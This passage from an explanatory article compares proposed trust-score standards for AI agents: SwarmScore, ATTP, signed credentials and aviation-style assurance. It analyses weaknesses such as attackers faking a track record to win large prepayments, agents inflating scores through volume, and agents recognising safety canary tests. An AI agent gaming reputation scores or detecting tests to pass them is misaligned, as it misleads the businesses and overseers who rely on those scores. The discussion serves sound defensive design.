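The score counts jobs regardless of their value. An attacker could complete 100 easy browser tasks and 50 jobs at $1 each, accept a $10,000 job, receive $7,500 up front and disappear. Stone lists this kind of attack, including the use of fake buyers, and refers readers to section 15 for a full treatment, but that section contains only a note that the draft needs no entries in internet registries. Stone also refers to an appeals process in section 11.3, which doesn't exist.

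Anyone can check the signature on a SwarmScore certificate, and a buyer that has the transaction data can recalculate the score. An auditor without the data has to request the logs from SwarmScore, which may be incomplete. In Stone's example, an agent that succeeded in 38 of 40 paid jobs has a score of 456 in one field and 455 in another, perhaps because of how the software rounds decimals. A one-point difference could decide whether an agent is in the standard tier.

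### Common tests

SwarmScore V1 doesn't measure safety or honesty. Stone's second version adds a safety component worth 100 points, based on "canary prompts", which are hidden tests of how an agent responds to unsafe requests. If the maximum total is still 1,000, an agent that failed every safety test could score 900.

Giving every agent the same tests meets several of the conditions for comparing scores, as Gray Swan's fixed scenarios did for cheating. But a group of language models grades some of the canary responses, and Stone describes that group as opaque, so an outsider can't repeat the grading. Agents may also recognise the tests.

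Who runs the tests also matters, because a company that sells scores could pick prompts that suit its customers. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, says it will hand the prompts over to a community body that no single vendor controls. NIST may be better placed to run such tests. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that evaluates models on data it keeps secret. However, the programme tests models rather than deployments.

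### Common levels

Sharif's Agent Trust Transport Protocol (ATTP) standardises what happens after an agent has been scored. Each level has a payment limit:

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 |

The $240 grinder refund requires L3, which takes a new agent at least 38 days and at least 125 successful actions to reach. Reaching L4 takes another 90 days without an anomaly, and a single critical anomaly at L4 sends the agent back to L2. All of an owner's agents also share one spending limit, so creating thousands of agents doesn't help a thief who has only one verified identity.

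These are sensible protections, but the same level can mean different things in different deployments. The score starts as a weighted average of five parts: whether the agent's code matches the approved version, its success rate, how consistent its behaviour is, how long it has been running, and its record of anomalies. Each part has a default weight of 20%, but issuers may change the weights as long as none exceeds 40%.

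Suppose that an agent has 100 for code, running time and anomalies, but only 40 for success and consistency:

| Weights | Score | Level | Limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each | 76 | L3 | $1,000 |
| 40% each for code and running time, the rest shared equally | 92 | L4 | $50,000 |
| 40% each for success and consistency, the rest shared equally | 52 | L2 | $100 |

All three issuers would be following the draft, but the agent's limit could differ by a factor of 500 if it has served the waiting periods.

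Sharif then adds half a point for every successful action and subtracts points for anomalies and blocked actions. The draft doesn't cap this bonus, so 200 successes in a row are enough to raise any score to 100. The large retailer's agent, with 50,000 actions a day, could do this in under six minutes, while the small shop's agent would need more than three days. Other companies can look up an agent's score and level, but the draft forbids the issuer from showing them the parts that make up the score, so they couldn't tell whether an agent reached 100 by performing well or just by completing many actions.

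### Common evidence

Another approach is to standardise the facts and leave the scoring to others. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's reputation could be a portfolio of signed credentials instead of a single score. After checking an agent's work, a client issues a statement that the agent completed a particular task on a particular date to a particular specification. A company that needs legal documents translated could then look for agents with credentials for legal translation from an issuer it respects. For the payment company, 300 credentials from banks for undisputed refunds above $200 would be far more useful than an overall score of 0.8.

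Clients issue these credentials for successes, so the payment company can't calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many jobs the agent has done. An agent with 300 credentials may have done 300 jobs or 3,000. A ledger of all completed tasks, which Tomašev and colleagues also describe, would record failures as well. They also point out that an agent can damage its record by faithfully carrying out a malicious person's instructions. The evidence would therefore have to show whether the instructions or the agent's work was at fault.

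Al-Refai and colleagues look to aviation and car safety, where engineers took decades to agree on graded levels of assurance. In aviation, software whose failure could crash an aircraft must meet much stricter requirements than software that plays passengers' films. The danger determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce, whereas under ATTP an agent with a good record gets more dangerous permissions. If agents were treated like aviation software, one that only drafts refunds might need a few hundred checked examples, while one that can send $50,000 might also need independent tests and a proof that it can't exceed its limit.

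Al-Refai and colleagues acknowledge that agents are a long way from such a system. Test results for an agent that manages a power grid and an agent that plans drone flights have no common unit of evidence. Frequent updates are another obstacle. Aviation assurance depends on engineers reassessing software when it changes, and a vendor may change an agent's model every few weeks.

So far, NIST's work on agents has also focused more on evidence and control than on scores. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In October, NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, minimal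 and temporary access, and a log that it can't alter. Fixed rules should determine what it may access. The principles in this summary don't include a trust score, but an issuer would need a reliable identity and a complete log to calculate one, so the principles could make later scores easier to verify.

### Who is behind the proposals

AGTP, SwarmScore and ATTP are individual Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops the internet's technical standards, and each draft expires after six months unless the author renews it. Publication doesn't mean the IETF endorses the idea. Sharif labels the ATTP draft "Standards Track", but that is only the author's intention. The June version was due to expire on December 5, 2026. Hood calls AGTP's trust specification an early working draft in which the list of parts and the calculation method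 are placeholders. Stone also proposed SwarmScore to a World Wide Web Consortium community group in March 2026. HOL's *HCS-25* is marked as in progress, and its lists of signals and sources are incomplete.

Some authors would benefit commercially if their proposal became the standard. The sample SwarmScore certificate names Stone's company as the issuer, and the sample ATTP response comes from Sharif's company, CyberSecAI. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* promotes a "Dynamic Trust Index". The index would combine three layers of evidence, including live data on agents' success rates, and build on GoDaddy's own naming system for agents. These commercial interests don't make the designs wrong, but a company that sells scores has little reason to tell customers they could manage without one.

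Nobody seems to have published figures on how many agents have any of these scores. The examples in the specifications are samples, so it is also unclear how the formulas would behave with real agents.

### One score or several measures

The best argument for a common score is that the payment company has to make one decision about each payment. If it receives five measures, somebody has to decide how much each one matters. A large company can hire people to work that out, but a small shop would probably guess the weights or look only at the measure it understands. A common score would let companies share this work and pool their results. If a hundred payment companies used the same score, they could soon establish how often agents scoring 0.8 cause a loss, which none of them could do alone with a private formula.

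Reporting separate measures lets each user apply its own weights and avoids a total score, which can hide a serious gap. Al-Refai and colleagues compared agent systems on safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security. Apart from frameworks built for testing, none was strong on more than two or three of the five. They therefore propose a standard scorecard that would report measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and the completeness of the audit trail next to an agent's success rate.

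A common formula would also be a more attractive target. Suppose it costs an attacker $500 to build a fake record, and a high score is worth $300 on each marketplace. If 40 marketplaces use different measures, the attacker loses $200 on each and has no reason to try. If all 40 accept the same score, one fake record earns

40 × $300 − $500 = $11,500

Supporters of a common score can answer that more people would examine a shared formula for weaknesses, and that one correction would protect all 40 marketplaces. Shared encryption standards improve this way. But encryption stays secure when everyone knows the method because each user has a secret key. A trust formula has no such key, so an attacker who reads the published formula can learn which 50 jobs to fake.

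The profile seems the safer choice for now, as long as everyone defines its measures the same way, because readers can calculate a single number from the profile but can't recover the profile from that number. The case for a common number is stronger where the outcome is clear and someone other than the issuer can observe it. For instance, payment companies could avoid the need for weights by agreeing to publish how many of an agent's refunds banks dispute within 90 days, per 1,000 refunds and separately for small and large amounts.
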